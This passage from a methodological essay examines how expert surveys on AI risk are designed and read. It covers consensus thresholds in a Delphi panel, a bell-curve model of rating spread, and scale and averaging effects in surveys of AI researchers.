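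They also warn against adding the risks together. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if they all led to the same catastrophe. The study didn't measure how the risks were related, and many of them overlap.

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. But a catastrophe in those tournaments meant about 800 million deaths, so the two sets of numbers could both be right. Comparing them is therefore little help in judging whether the panel was too pessimistic.

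### Why consensus was rare in the middle

The same experts rated how vulnerable seven groups, such as AI users and developers, were to each risk. They chose a level from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely") or answered "don't know". They reached consensus on 81% of the pairs of group and risk with a median rating of 5, but on only 14% of those with a median of 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). The researchers conclude that experts agree most on who is highly vulnerable and disagree more on mid-level judgments.

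The consensus rule makes this result likely even if experts disagree equally about everything. It requires at least 90% of answers to be within one level of the median. The paper's methods section also requires more than 60% to be exactly at the median, but the supplement gives this threshold as more than 50%. The chart notes mention only the 90% requirement.

A median of 5 means that at least half the panel chose 5, so the extra condition is already met or almost met. The scale also stops at 5, so an expert who considers one group even more vulnerable than "extremely" can't give it a higher rating, and the results hide her disagreement with experts who used the word in its ordinary sense. When the median is 3, the ratings can show disagreement in both directions.

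To see how large this effect is, suppose each expert's opinion is a position on a line where every level is one unit wide, and the opinions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the curve is centred on level 3 or level 5, the answers are:

| Centre of opinion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Within one level of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | 7% | 24% | 38% | 24% | 7% | 87% |
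| Level 5 | 0% | 1% | 6% | 24% | 69% | 93% |

The second panel reaches consensus under every version of the rule, and the first under none. Yet the experts' opinions are equally far apart in both. The largest standard deviation that still produces a consensus depends on the median:

| Rule | Median of 3 | Median of 2 or 4 | Median of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% within one level | 0.91 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
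| Also more than 50% at the median | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.17 |
| Also more than 60% at the median | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1.17 |

Under the strictest version, experts can be twice as far apart at the top of the scale as in the middle and still count as agreeing. Even under the simplest version, a median of 3 is at a disadvantage because it is the only one with answers on both sides that are too far away to count. With a median of 2, for example, only 4 and 5 are too far away.

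This doesn't prove that the experts disagreed equally. A panel can have a median of 5 without reaching consensus, for example with 55% at 5, 30% at 4 and 15% at 3. Experts may also find it easier to recognise extreme vulnerability than to tell "minimally" from "moderately". An analyst could check by estimating the spread of opinion behind the answers with a model like the one above, instead of counting how many panels reach consensus.

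The study's procedure could have increased agreement at every level. Experts saw the distribution of other people's answers before the later rounds, and the form already contained their own previous answers, which they could leave unchanged without thinking again. Sharing reasons can help experts correct mistakes, but agreement after three rounds is weaker evidence than agreement among experts who haven't seen each other's answers.

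### AI researchers on concern and outcomes

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the survey is more useful here as an example of survey design than as a guide to current opinion. It included a scale with a midpoint and one without.

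One question asked how much concern various scenarios deserved, such as the spread of false information. The four answers were "no", "a little", "substantial" and "extreme" concern. This unipolar scale has no middle level between "a little" and "substantial", so a researcher who is moderately concerned has to round up or down. In the Norwegian trial of difficulty scales, fewer people reported "much difficulty" when "moderate difficulty" was available. If AI researchers behave similarly, adding "moderate concern" would lower the share who choose "substantial" or "extreme".

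The difference could determine whether journalists report that most researchers are concerned. Suppose 48% of those with an opinion choose one of the top two levels, but a fifth of the sample has no opinion. If those with no opinion split evenly between "a little" and "substantial", the share of the whole sample in the top two levels is 48.4%. If two thirds of them choose "substantial", perhaps because it seems the more responsible answer, the share rises to 51.7%.

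Another question was about the long-run effects of advanced AI on humanity. Researchers divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with a roughly neutral one in the middle. This is a true bipolar scale, so the middle can mean "neither good nor bad", but researchers can also use it for large benefits and harms that cancel out, or because they have no idea. A researcher who puts 40% there may therefore expect AI to have very little effect or very large effects.

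*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) reports that the median researcher gave about 5% to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. This is far below the 20% of an even split across five categories, but the even split could still have influenced the answer. A researcher who thought such an outcome impossible but gave the even split a weight of 0.25 would also answer 5%. Others may choose 5% as a convenient round number for "unlikely, but I can't exclude it". Distinguishing these reasons would require a second version of the survey with different categories.

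The level of concern doesn't translate into a probability either. Someone may think that human extinction deserves extreme concern because it would be so terrible, and still give it a 1% chance. Someone else may give the same answer because she thinks extinction is likely. Answers to one question therefore can't be used to check answers to the other, although the same people answered both.

An average near the middle of a bipolar scale can be misleading, as a smaller survey of AI experts shows. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), respondents rated statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The average for "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" was 2.98, almost exactly neutral. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) Yet 42% agreed with the statement, and the AI safety researchers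 averaged 1.86, while the academics and engineers averaged about 3.

This kind of average depends on whom the organisers invite. If half the respondents had been safety researchers and the other half had averaged 3.05, the overall average would have been about 2.5, and the experts would have appeared to reject the statement.
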